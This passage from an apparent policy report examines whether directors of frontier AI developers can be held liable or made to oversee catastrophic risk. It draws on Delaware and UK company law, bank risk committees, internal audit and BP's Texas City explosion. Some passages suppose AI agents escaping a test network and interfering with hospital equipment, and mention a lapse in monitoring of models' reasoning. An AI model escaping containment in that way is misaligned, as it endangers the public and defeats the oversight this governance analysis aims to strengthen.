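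The argument also applies to the AI example. Suppose that $1 trillion of the uncompensated harm falls on other listed companies, and that an index fund owns 1% of every company, including the developer. The release gives the fund an expected gain of $50 million on its shares in the developer, but an expected loss of $100 million on its other shares. On financial grounds alone, the fund would want the board to refuse. A founder with most of his wealth in the developer would want the release, and at several developers the founder's vote is decisive.

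This reasoning still leaves out most of the victims. In the example, the other $3.5 trillion of harm falls on people and governments rather than on listed companies, so the index fund has no financial reason to count it. A stricter standard of care would not be enough to fix this. Lawmakers would also have to change whose losses count, because if judges kept measuring care by what is good for the company, directors who had carefully calculated a $5 billion gain would not have breached their duty.

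Another objection is that liability could make directors too cautious. A director who approves a release might have to pay if it goes wrong, but she receives almost none of the benefit if the model helps to cure a disease. This would tempt her to reject releases that are good for society, and capable people might decline to join the board. Capping damages at a few years of directors' pay would reduce this problem. The penalty would then be tiny compared with the harm, but it could still make a part-time director read her board papers more carefully.

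Judges would also have to decide after a disaster whether taking the risk had been careless, something Delaware's courts have always tried to avoid. They would have much less to guide them than in a bank case, where they could draw on capital rules, official inspections and a long record of failures, so their judgments would be harder to predict. But capital rules and inspections also restrain a bank when its directors do not. An AI developer faces fewer outside restraints, so the case for making its directors personally liable is stronger, even though judges would find it harder to assess their conduct well.

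## Directors' duties in the United Kingdom

A UK director can owe her company damages for ordinary carelessness, whereas a Delaware director is liable for poor oversight only if she acted in bad faith. The UK's rules are therefore formally stricter, but very few people can enforce them, and English judges are about as reluctant as American ones to second-guess a business decision.

The parent companies of the leading American developers are not UK companies, but Google DeepMind does much of its work in London through a UK subsidiary, whose directors have the same duties as those of any other UK company.

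### The company's success and the standard of care

Under section 170 of the *Companies Act 2006*, directors owe their duties to the company, as they do in Delaware. Section 172 requires a director to act in the way she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. In doing so, she must have regard to other matters, including the long-term consequences of her decisions, the interests of employees, the company's effect on the community and the environment, and its reputation for high standards of conduct.

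The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* call this principle "enlightened shareholder value". The people who might die in an engineered pandemic are part of the community, so a director must consider them, but only when working out what is good for shareholders. The duty is a little wider than in an ordinary Delaware corporation and narrower than in a public benefit corporation. A UK company can go further. If its purposes include something other than its members' benefit, section 172 requires the directors to pursue those purposes, so a developer could write a safety mission into its constitution.

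Section 174 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge and experience that anyone doing her job should have. She must also use any further knowledge and experience she actually has. A retired retailer on an AI developer's board therefore can't use her ignorance of software as a defence. A professor of machine learning on the same board must meet the retailer's standard and is also held to a higher one, so she could be in breach for missing a flaw in a test report that only a specialist would notice, while the retailer is not. In the Citigroup case, Chancellor Chandler of Delaware refused to hold the board's financial experts to a stricter test. The UK rule makes sense for a company that appointed the professor for her knowledge, but it also gives her a reason to decline the seat.

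Section 232 of the Companies Act 2006 voids any provision that exempts a director from liability to the company for negligence or breach of duty. A Delaware-style exculpation clause would therefore have no effect. If the directors in the hospital example ran a UK company and had approved the release without reading a test report, they would owe the company the $100 million it lost, if it could prove that reading the report would have prevented the loss. The company may buy insurance for its directors and indemnify them against some claims by outsiders, but it cannot indemnify them against damages they owe the company.

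Shareholders can forgive a director's breach of duty afterwards by ratifying it. A judge can also excuse a director under section 1157, *Power of court to grant relief in certain cases*, if she acted honestly and reasonably and ought fairly to be excused.

A director can be negligent and still be found to have acted reasonably, as a judge held in the 1993 case *Re D'Jan of London*. The director had signed an insurance form without reading it, the form contained a wrong answer, and the insurer refused to pay after a fire. The judge excused part of his liability, partly because he and his wife owned the company and he had not foreseeably put anyone else's interests at risk. Directors who carelessly release a dangerous AI model could hardly make the same argument about risk to others.

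### Barings and the duty to supervise

The Act does not specify how closely a director must supervise the people who do the work. The best-known guidance comes from the collapse of the investment bank Barings in February 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, reported profits that made up a substantial part of the group's total while he was losing about £827 million. Barings' London office meanwhile sent him £300 million. The Dutch group ING then bought the bank for £1.

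*Directors' Duties*, a University of Zurich case study, lists the failures of three of the bank's directors. They left Leeson in charge of both the trading and the back office that recorded it, so he was in effect checking his own work. They never had anyone assess his business objectively, although its profits were unusually high, and they did not challenge his growing requests for money.

In *Re Barings Plc (No 5)*, Judge Jonathan Parker held that directors have a continuing duty, together and individually, to know enough about the company's business to do their jobs. They may delegate work and trust the people who do it to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise it. The supervision required depends on facts such as the director's role and the size of the company, and better-paid directors have to do more.

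These propositions apply easily to AI. If the team that trains a model also designs, runs and grades its safety tests, it has the same control over its own results as Leeson had over his. A director should be as curious about surprisingly good safety scores as about surprisingly good profits. Under Parker's propositions, she does not need to be able to run the tests herself, but she should know what the company tests for and who checks the results.

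The government brought *Barings* to have the directors banned, not to recover money. Under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a court must disqualify a director if the company has become insolvent and her conduct makes her unfit to manage a company. The government need not prove that she caused a loss, but it must show serious incompetence, not just a mistake. Parker banned the three directors for four, five and six years. The UK disqualifies roughly a thousand directors a year, most of them from small failed companies. The government can also seek a ban in the public interest when the company is still solvent.

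The disqualification statute does not distinguish between outside directors and executives, as the law firm Mills & Reeve notes in *Disqualification of non-executive director* (2022). In 2005 a court disqualified the deputy chairman of Finelist, who also chaired its audit committee, for three years. He had failed to deal properly with serious allegations about the company's finances and its finance director, according to CMS's *Delegation or abdication* (2005). Mishcon de Reya describes the disqualification of another outside director, whom the judge found "blind as to what was actually happening" at his company.

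In Delaware, Boeing's directors avoided liability even though they had apparently not asked what the aviation regulator's letters were about. An English judge applying *Barings* could treat the same failure as a breach of duty.

### The climate claim against Shell's board

English courts have had one prominent chance to decide how a board must handle a global danger. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court for permission to sue Shell's eleven directors on the company's behalf over their management of climate risk. English lawyers call this a derivative claim, and it works like a derivative suit in Delaware.

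Shell had promised to reach net zero emissions by 2050. ClientEarth argued that the board had no credible way of getting there. Shell aimed to halve the emissions from its own operations by 2030, but it had no interim target for the total emissions from customers burning its fuel, which made up more than 90% of the whole. It was also still investing in new oil and gas projects. ClientEarth said that these would lose value as the world moved away from fossil fuels, so the strategy threatened shareholders' money as well as the climate. It added that the directors had no proper plan for obeying a Dutch court, which had ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% by 2030. (A Dutch appeal court overturned that order in 2024.)

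At the first stage, a shareholder must show a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would justify permission if unanswered. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (2023), the judge, William Trower, refused permission on the papers in May 2023 and again in July after a hearing. He accepted that Shell faced material risks from climate change but found no prima facie case that its directors had breached their duties in responding to them.

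Trower's main reason was that directors are responsible for balancing climate risk against everything else. ClientEarth had argued for specific duties, such as a duty to give climate risk "appropriate weight". Trower held that these duties conflicted with the Act, which leaves the weighing to the directors. A director breaches section 172 only if she did not honestly believe that she was serving the company, so an honest but unreasonable belief is not a breach. Under section 174, ClientEarth had to show that the strategy fell outside the range open to reasonable directors. It had criticized one part of the directors' decision-making without explaining how they had misjudged the balance between that part and the rest.

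ClientEarth's evidence was also weak. Its main witness was one of its own lawyers, who said that he had no expertise in climate science, economics or forecasting oil prices. Trower gave very little weight to the opinions this witness had gathered from other people. Trower held that a claimant needs expert evidence, even at the first stage, to accuse eleven people of acting as no reasonable director would. He also saw no universally accepted method for reaching targets like Shell's.

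ClientEarth asked for a declaration that the directors had breached their duties and an order that they adopt a lawful climate strategy and comply with the Dutch ruling. It did not seek damages. Trower thought the order was too vague to enforce, since judges would have to settle repeated disputes about how Shell was running its business. He thought the declaration would serve no purpose, because shareholders could express their disapproval by voting.

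Shell's shareholders had backed its strategy with 88.4% of the votes in 2021, and a progress report with 80% a year later. The investors who formally supported the suit held about 0.17% of the shares. Trower inferred from ClientEarth's holding of 27 shares, and from the size and cost of the case, that it was pursuing its own policy agenda. He held that a claim is not brought in good faith if the shareholder would never have brought it without such an agenda.

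The Court of Appeal refused to hear an appeal on November 14, 2023. ClientEarth complains in *Court fails to engage with key climate risk arguments* (2023) that the judges gave Shell a "free pass" and never considered the merits. The directors never had to defend their strategy at trial, but Trower examined the evidence at some length, and his point about experts is hard to rebut.

The judge's reasoning about ClientEarth's 27 shares in Shell is less convincing. Any member of a company can apply for permission to continue a derivative claim, however few shares they own, because Parliament set no minimum. If a small stake is itself evidence of bad faith, judges have partly created a minimum themselves. Large investors would easily pass this test, but they seldom sue.

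### What a shareholder worried about AI would need

A campaign group with 27 shares in a listed UK developer would probably fail in the same way if it alleged that the board's safety strategy was too weak. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and there is no accepted method for measuring it. Stelling and colleagues found that developers have barely defined any limits, so a judge could hardly find that a board had chosen one outside the reasonable range.

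A pension fund with 3% of the shares could bring a much stronger claim about a specific failure. Suppose the company had promised to test a model for its ability to help with biological weapons, the directors approved the release without asking for the results, and an attack followed that cost the company £5 billion. The fund would complain that the directors had not informed themselves, so it would not be asking the judge to rebalance anything. It could call an expert on testing, and it would seek damages, which a judge does not have to supervise. It would have to prove only carelessness, not bad faith.

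A shareholder suing the directors might have trouble finding out what they had asked. Delaware shareholders can demand board minutes under § 220, but UK shareholders have no general right to see them, and ClientEarth had to rely largely on published documents. After a real disaster, a public inquiry would probably make the board papers public, though that could take years.

Cost is another deterrent, because in England the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs. But Trower's later ruling on costs, *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (2023), notes that a company that joins in uninvited at the first stage normally bears its own. Shell joined in anyway, with three senior barristers and a junior, according to *ClientEarth v Shell* (2024), a London School of Economics commentary.

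*ClientEarth* also ties directors' duties less closely to lawbreaking than Delaware law does. Trower held that English law has no separate duty to make a company obey a foreign court, so the only question was whether the directors' response had breached their ordinary duties. By the same reasoning, directors who let a UK company break California's SB 53 would not automatically be in breach. A claimant would have to show that they had been careless or had not honestly believed that breaking the law was good for the company. Under Delaware's *Massey* ruling, knowingly breaking the law for profit is in itself disloyal.

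### Whether a small chance of ruin is enough

Directors' duties change when a company is close to insolvency, because its creditors then stand to lose more than its shareholders. If a 1% chance of insolvency also changed these duties, the board of a frontier AI developer would have to consider the interests of the people the company might be unable to pay.

The UK Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA and others* (2022). A company, AWA, was liable for part of the cost of cleaning up a polluted river. In May 2009 its directors paid a dividend of €135 million to its only shareholder, Sequana. AWA was still solvent, but nobody knew how large the pollution bill would be, so there was a real risk that AWA would one day run out of money. It became insolvent almost ten years later, and a company that had acquired AWA's legal claims sued the directors for the dividend.

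Directors have to consider creditors' interests when the company is insolvent or on the edge of it, or when an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. The judges were unanimous that a real risk of insolvency was not enough. The worse the company's finances then become, the more weight directors should give to creditors' interests. Once an insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable, those interests come first.

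A release with a 1% chance of bankrupting the developer is therefore far below the threshold. The victims of a future attack also would not be creditors when the board votes, since nobody has harmed them yet. If each release carried an independent 1% chance of bankruptcy, the company would more likely than not be bankrupt after 69 releases, but a board that considers each release separately might never face a decision that made insolvency probable.

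*Sequana* could still help victims after a disaster. If a UK subsidiary faced damages far larger than its assets, its directors could not simply send its remaining cash to the parent as a dividend. The parent's approval would not change this, because shareholders cannot ratify a breach of the directors' duty to consider creditors' interests. This would leave more money for victims, though the rule would have done nothing to prevent the harm.

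### Who could sue Google DeepMind's directors

Under section 260 of the *Companies Act 2006*, only members of a company can ask to bring a derivative claim, so employees, victims and campaigners without shares cannot. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* confirm that the claim can be based on a director's negligence, even if the director gained nothing from it.

Under section 263 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a judge must refuse a member permission to continue a derivative claim if a director trying to promote the company's success would not pursue it, or if the company authorized the conduct beforehand or has ratified it since. Otherwise, the judge considers the member's good faith and how important the claim is to the company, and pays particular attention to the views of members with no personal interest in it. Those views could matter at a company whose founder holds most of the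 votes and has approved everything the board did.

Google DeepMind's UK company has a single shareholder, its parent. The parent can sue the directors without a derivative suit, by replacing them and having the new directors bring the claim for the company. It is unlikely to want to, because it would probably have approved a dangerous release. It could also ratify the directors' carelessness with one signature while the company was solvent. Private parties are therefore very unlikely to enforce the strict duty of care in section 174 against these directors, unless the parent sells the company, falls out with them or lets the company fail. If the company failed, a liquidator could sue the directors for the creditors' benefit.

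Alphabet's shareholders might bring a double derivative claim, in which a shareholder of the parent sues over a wrong done to the subsidiary. In the two such cases Trower cites, the courts applied judge-made rules older than the Act. Those rules generally require that the wrongdoers control the company and gained from the wrong, so a claim of carelessness alone would probably fail. The shareholders could also sue Alphabet's directors in Delaware for ignoring danger at the subsidiary, but there they would need to prove bad faith.

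A director can be disqualified even if no shareholder is willing to sue. Since 2015 the government has also been able to ask a court to make a disqualified director compensate the creditors of an insolvent company for losses she caused. Those creditors would include people with claims for damages against an insolvent developer, so this is one of the few ways a director's own money could reach the victims.

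### Statutes that punish individuals

Some UK statutes go further and penalize the people in charge directly. One covers workplace safety and two cover banking.

| Law | What the authorities must prove | Maximum penalty | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 37, Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | The company committed a safety offense with the director's consent or connivance, or because of her neglect | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine | Regular, with dozens of prosecutions in some years |
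| Senior Managers Regime, since 2016 | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | An unlimited fine and a ban from the industry | A handful of fines |
| Section 36, Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 | A senior manager knew that a decision might cause the bank to fail, her conduct fell far below what was reasonable, and the bank failed because of the decision | Seven years in prison and an unlimited fine | No publicly known prosecution |

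Under current law, section 37 is the provision most likely to apply to an AI developer. The 1974 Act requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their work, so far as is reasonably practicable, and a company can be guilty even if nobody is hurt. "Neglect" under section 37 includes cases where a director did not know of the danger but the circumstances should have made her ask. In 2008, Parliament made prison available for most offenses under the Act. If a London laboratory's AI agents escaped a test environment and interfered with a hospital's equipment, a prosecutor could argue that the laboratory had exposed patients to a risk that better containment would have prevented. The argument would be much harder to make if a customer on another continent misused a finished model. No prosecutor appears to have tried either argument.

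The Senior Managers Regime establishes in advance who is responsible for what. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The chairs of the board and its risk and audit committees count as senior managers, but ordinary outside directors do not. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed a supplier properly. A failed move to a new computer system had locked many customers out of their accounts. An executive who relied on an AI supplier's assurances without checking them could make a similar mistake.

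Parliament softened the regime in 2016. It had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but instead it required regulators to prove that managers had not. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed further changes to make the regime cheaper for firms.

The offense of causing a bank to fail is the closest UK parallel to an offense for catastrophic AI risk, because it is aimed at people who knowingly risk something others depend on. It also covers a manager who could have stopped such a risk from being taken and did not. The offense has not been used, but this proves little because few British banks have failed since it came into force in 2016. A prosecutor would have to prove both what the manager knew and that her decision caused the failure. These would also be hard to prove under an AI version of the offense, and the evidence about the cause might be worse. An AI version would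 also have to apply even if the company had not collapsed, because a model could kill thousands of people while its developer stayed solvent.

In 2024 the UK government promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, would have required companies that develop or use AI to appoint a responsible AI officer, but it would not have made that officer or any director personally liable.

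## Risk committees and internal audit

Delaware and UK law both let a board decide how to oversee risk. Many boards delegate oversight of the company's main risks to a risk committee made up of directors. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, and Boeing's board agreed to form one for aircraft safety only after two crashes.

### What a committee can do that a full board cannot

A full board has to cover strategy, accounts, pay and acquisitions in about seven meetings a year, so a paper on dangerous capabilities may get twenty minutes. A committee of four directors that meets monthly to discuss only these risks can read the whole test report, question the people who wrote it and remember what managers promised last time. It can also meet without the chief executive, who usually sits on the full board. Because the board has assigned the task to named directors, none of them can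 assume that another director is doing it.

A committee still needs the means to do its job. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Thursday, and on Monday a tester finds that it can sometimes plan a cyberattack from start to finish. Without a written mandate that covers such findings, managers can treat this one as an engineering problem and never tell the committee. If the committee consists of the chief executive's business partners, they may hear about the finding and approve the release anyway. A member who understands testing can ask how hard the tester tried to make the model misbehave. A chief risk officer, who heads the risk staff, can tell the committee what the chief executive would prefer to leave out, provided that he cannot fire her without its consent. With its own budget, the committee can hire an outside laboratory to repeat the test before the release. It also needs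 the power to stop the release, because managers can reject its advice even when it is right.

The main disadvantage of assigning oversight to a committee is that the other directors may stop monitoring the risk. Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee, but the directors who are not on it still owe the duty of oversight.

### Managers, risk staff and auditors

Committee members depend on information from employees. The "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020, divides those employees by role. In the first line, managers operate the controls and own the risks of whatever they run. In the second, risk and compliance staff advise managers and challenge their decisions. In the third, internal auditors test whether the controls work, including those the risk staff operate, and report to the board.

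At an AI developer, the researchers who run hacking tests would be responsible for keeping their agents inside the test network. Risk staff would set the containment standard and object to any test that fell short of it. Internal auditors might later pick thirty tests at random and check in the network logs whether containment was switched on. Barings had no such separation in Singapore, where Nick Leeson both made trades and kept the records of them.

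The model can fail if people in each role relax because they expect someone else to catch mistakes. It can also be hard to tell which role someone has. Stelling and colleagues could not determine whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. The officer approved decisions to train and deploy AI models and also oversaw compliance with the policy that governed those decisions.

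### What the law requires of banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress required large listed banks to have risk committees. Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) originally applied to banks with at least $10 billion in assets, and Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018. At least one committee member must have experience in identifying, assessing and managing risk at large, complex firms. The Federal Reserve's rules require a written charter, meetings at least every quarter, and an independent chair who has not worked for the bank in the previous three years. The chief risk officer must report to both the committee and the chief executive.

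Requiring only one expert is a modest standard, because she can explain a report to her colleagues but they may be unable to tell when she is wrong.

Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee met 18 times in 2022. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

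The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse found that the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. It also found that managers had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the board had not held them accountable for managing those risks. In May 2022, supervisors had told the bank to improve its board oversight, risk management and internal audit.

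The review also described how managers responded when the bank's own model showed too much exposure to rising interest rates. They changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank, which lowered the measured risk even though the bank still held the same bonds.

A developer can do something similar with a safety limit. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning may be sound in a particular case, since there is little benefit in withholding a capability that criminals already have. But the managers who want the release would be judging whether the conditions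 are met, so a committee needs someone independent to tell it when an assumption has changed and who asked for the change.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, became chair. In November 2025, the other three members also sat on the company's board (Fortune, 2025).

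The OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee in September 2026. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend. He now advises the US government's center for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Choosing committee members is difficult because many of the people who know most about frontier models have, like him, worked for the companies that build them. He would still pass the three-year test that the Federal Reserve applies to the chairs of banks' risk committees.

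The committee gained much more formal power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract with the company gives it an effective right of approval over actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits, for example because it does not trust the tests the model passed. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

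The *Preparedness Framework*, written before the restructuring, describes a weaker arrangement. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the chief executive appoints its members for one-year terms and may decide without it. The committee can demand reports and review his decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

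The committee's powers compare well with those of a bank's risk committee, but its sources of information do not.

| | Large US bank | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | Required | A 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI has not published |
| Independence | The chair must be independent | The chair may not sit on the company's board |
| Expertise | One member with experience of risk at large firms | At least two AI researchers |
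| Risk staff | The chief risk officer reports to the committee | The chief executive appoints the advisory group |
| Power over a single decision | Not required by the rule | Can halt a release |

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same safety information the board does. This doesn't help if managers have told the board nothing. The committee can ask for more, but its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. If members doubt a test result and have only the managers' account of it, they can either impose a very expensive delay or accept the account.

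OpenAI could fix this quickly. The agreement requires the company to lend the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this right to get its own analysts, and perhaps a risk officer whom Altman could not remove.

It is also unclear how much control the committee has over the safety rules. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code. The company's lawyers manage changes to the framework and present material ones to the committee "for oversight", a phrase that does not clearly include a veto. The committee's contractual right of approval might give it one, depending on how the unpublished contract defines safety and security. This matters because, under SB 53, a company can avoid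 breaking a promise by removing it from its framework first.

Two other groups of directors share the work. The company's board has an audit and risk committee of independent directors only, and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees large-scale risk for the purposes of EU law. If AI agents escaped from a test, all three groups would have a reason to investigate, and each could assume that another was doing so.

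### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 named no risk committee. The full board approved changes to the policy, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. Staff could anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer could go to a director. A board with seven seats is small enough to do much of a committee's work itself, but the chief executive has one of the seats. If Anthropic listed its shares on a US exchange, it would have to have an audit committee, but that committee's legally required work concerns the accounts.

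Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version replaced them with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, agreed in 2025 to create a board committee for risk and compliance as part of a settlement of a shareholder lawsuit over alleged antitrust violations. Meta's board has an audit and risk oversight committee and a privacy committee that the Federal Trade Commission required in 2019 after accusing the company of breaking its promises about users' data.

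Either company could assign catastrophic AI risk to one of these committees. But both created their specialized committees because of past legal trouble, and a board that waits for similar trouble over AI may not act until after a disaster.

### What the published policies promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Tentative phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

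| Developer | Board risk committee | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 34% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 25% | 50% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 21% |

Nine of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for a board risk committee. No developer scored well in all three governance columns. Naver, a South Korean internet company, tied for the best committee score but had the second-lowest score overall, so a developer can have a strong risk committee and a very weak safety policy.

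These scores measure companies' published policies, not their conduct. A detailed policy would score well even if the company broke every promise in it, and having careful directors would not make up for a vague one. xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Meta scored zero for internal audit because its AI framework gives auditors no role, though the company may still have auditors.

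The scores also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's 90% is based on a passage from before the restructuring, and Anthropic's scores are for a policy that it replaced in February 2026. The new version drops Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause on its own if necessary, though the company explained why at length.

### The case for internal audit

AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett was among the first to argue that frontier developers need internal auditors, in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023). He thought they could find weaknesses in risk management, give the board a more accurate picture of danger and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that auditors slow a company down and that there was little empirical evidence of their benefits. An audit department can also be as weak as the controls it is supposed to check, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

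Internal audit is common outside AI. The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, although Nasdaq, where Alphabet and Meta trade, does not. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a function would examine at a frontier developer. Auditors can check a model's behavior, the technical systems around it, or how the company makes decisions about it.

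An audit of a model might test whether its safety filters still block disguised requests for help with a weapon. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date as users discover new tricks, and the audit can delay a release. An audit of the surrounding systems might check who can copy an unreleased model and whether anyone would notice. An audit of decision-making might check whether the right people saw the right reports before approving each of the last five releases. This audit costs the least and stays valid longest, because committees change more slowly than models.

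Keeping up with new releases is a problem for any auditor. Developers make a major release roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so a company could replace a model twice while auditors are writing an annual report on it. Gomez and colleagues suggest different schedules for different audits, with some checks running continuously.

### Whether auditors know enough

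Critics object that auditors trained on accounts and computer security cannot judge a frontier model, and for some questions they are right. If a model scores badly on a test of biological knowledge, an ordinary auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the tester asked poor questions. The people who could tell are scarce, and most developers would rather have them build or test models than audit.

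Gomez and colleagues answer that only audits of the models themselves depend heavily on these specialists. Experienced security auditors can already examine access controls, logs and monitoring, and audits of decision-making need even less technical knowledge. For harder questions, a company could employ a permanent head of audit who brings in outside experts. She could limit what each expert sees, since each additional person with access to a model's code increases the risk of a leak.

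According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved in the Hugging Face incident. An auditor would not need to understand the models' reasoning to discover that. She would need a list of tests, a list of the tests the software had monitored, and permission to compare them.

Companies can probably hire auditors with technical skill more easily than they can make them independent. Auditors report to the board so that managers cannot punish them for bad news, but at Meta the chief executive holds enough votes to replace the board. A head of audit there could not rely on the directors to protect her in a serious dispute with him. A fixed term, or a right to report serious problems to a regulator, would give her some protection that doesn't depend on him.

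### Making directors sign

Auditors' reports are more useful if directors have to act on them. Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which applies to financial years starting on or after January 1, 2026, asks the board of a listed company to review the company's risk management each year and declare publicly whether its material controls were working on the last day of the financial year. The board should also describe any that were not and what the company is doing about them. A company can depart from the provision if it explains why.

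None of the leading American AI developers has its main listing in London, so the provision doesn't apply to them, but a similar rule would suit them. Under such a rule, a board might have to declare that on December 31 no AI agent in a hacking test could reach the open internet. A sensible director would want evidence before signing, and internal audit could supply it. Even an outside director who cannot read code would therefore have a personal reason to ask for an audit.

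The UK version has weaknesses that an AI rule should avoid. Boards choose which controls count as material, so a developer could leave out the containment of its agents, and no outside auditor has to confirm the declaration. The declaration also covers only one day, so a test network that let agents out in July could pass in December if engineers had repaired it by then. An AI version should name the controls every developer must include and cover the whole year.

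## Lessons from oil, nuclear power and electricity

Oil companies, nuclear operators and electric utilities have all had disasters that better oversight might have prevented, and the responses differed. After a refinery explosion, investigators told BP's board to change what it measured. Japanese shareholders sought damages from nuclear executives. American nuclear operators began inspecting one another, and California offered its utilities financial protection partly in return for safety expertise on their boards.

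### What BP's directors were counting

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). At the safety board's urging, BP paid for an independent review led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state.

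The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the pipes and tanks, where a failure can kill many people at once. BP had greatly improved its personal safety and took this as evidence that it was also managing process safety.

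The directors did hear about both. Every year, managers reported on safety to a committee of BP's board:

| Year covered | Injuries and deaths | Risk of a major accident |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Deaths down 38%, injuries causing lost workdays down 17% | Three serious incidents at one Scottish site; process safety is a key risk |
| 2001 | Among the best quarter of the industry | Equipment failure "remains a high risk issue" |
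| 2002 | Employee and contractor deaths down 25%, lost-workday injuries down 20% | No division has finished the repairs and changes its own accident investigations called for |
| 2003 | Injury frequency improved 16% | A fire at Texas City; divisions apply the process safety standard inconsistently |
| 2004 | Injury frequency improved 6% | "No material improvement" in staff's tolerance of broken safety rules |

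The middle column has a number for nearly every year, but few of the warnings in the last column include one. In the report for 2002, managers said they would track overdue equipment inspections and leaks. None of the later reports that the Baker panel read, through 2005, gave the committee those figures. Over the same period, leaks increased at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, and overdue inspections increased at another in Indiana. Managers did report that major incidents across the company had fallen from 63 to 37 in a year, but the panel thought such accidents were too rare for an annual trend to mean much. Even after the explosion, managers told the committee that performance without Texas City was "consistent with BP's historical improvement trend".

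Because each warning came with a plan, such as a new standard or monitoring program, a Delaware judge applying the tests from the second Boeing case would probably call most of the warnings yellow flags. But even a director without engineering training could have noticed that the company had promised two figures and never supplied them.

Part of the problem was that managers combined the data as they passed it upward, so senior executives did not receive figures for individual refineries. The government made a similar mistake. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reported that the federal workplace safety agency chose which sites to inspect largely by their injury rates. The agency had carried out only one process safety inspection at Texas City, according to CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight*.

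The Baker panel made ten recommendations, several of them for the board:

- Set goals for process safety, and back them with decisions about money, staff and pay.
- Receive reports of overdue safety work.
- Monitor leading indicators, such as late inspections, as well as lagging ones, such as fires.
- Hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report annually on BP's progress, and publish reports on it.

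The panel also suggested that outside directors help design executives' safety bonuses, and that one director be assigned to challenge how the company governs safety. The CSB wanted BP to add a director with expertise in process safety. The panel found that the board had fallen short of best practice but did not accuse it of breaking any legal duty. The panel never met the directors and relied on the committee's papers, parts of its minutes and interviews with managers.

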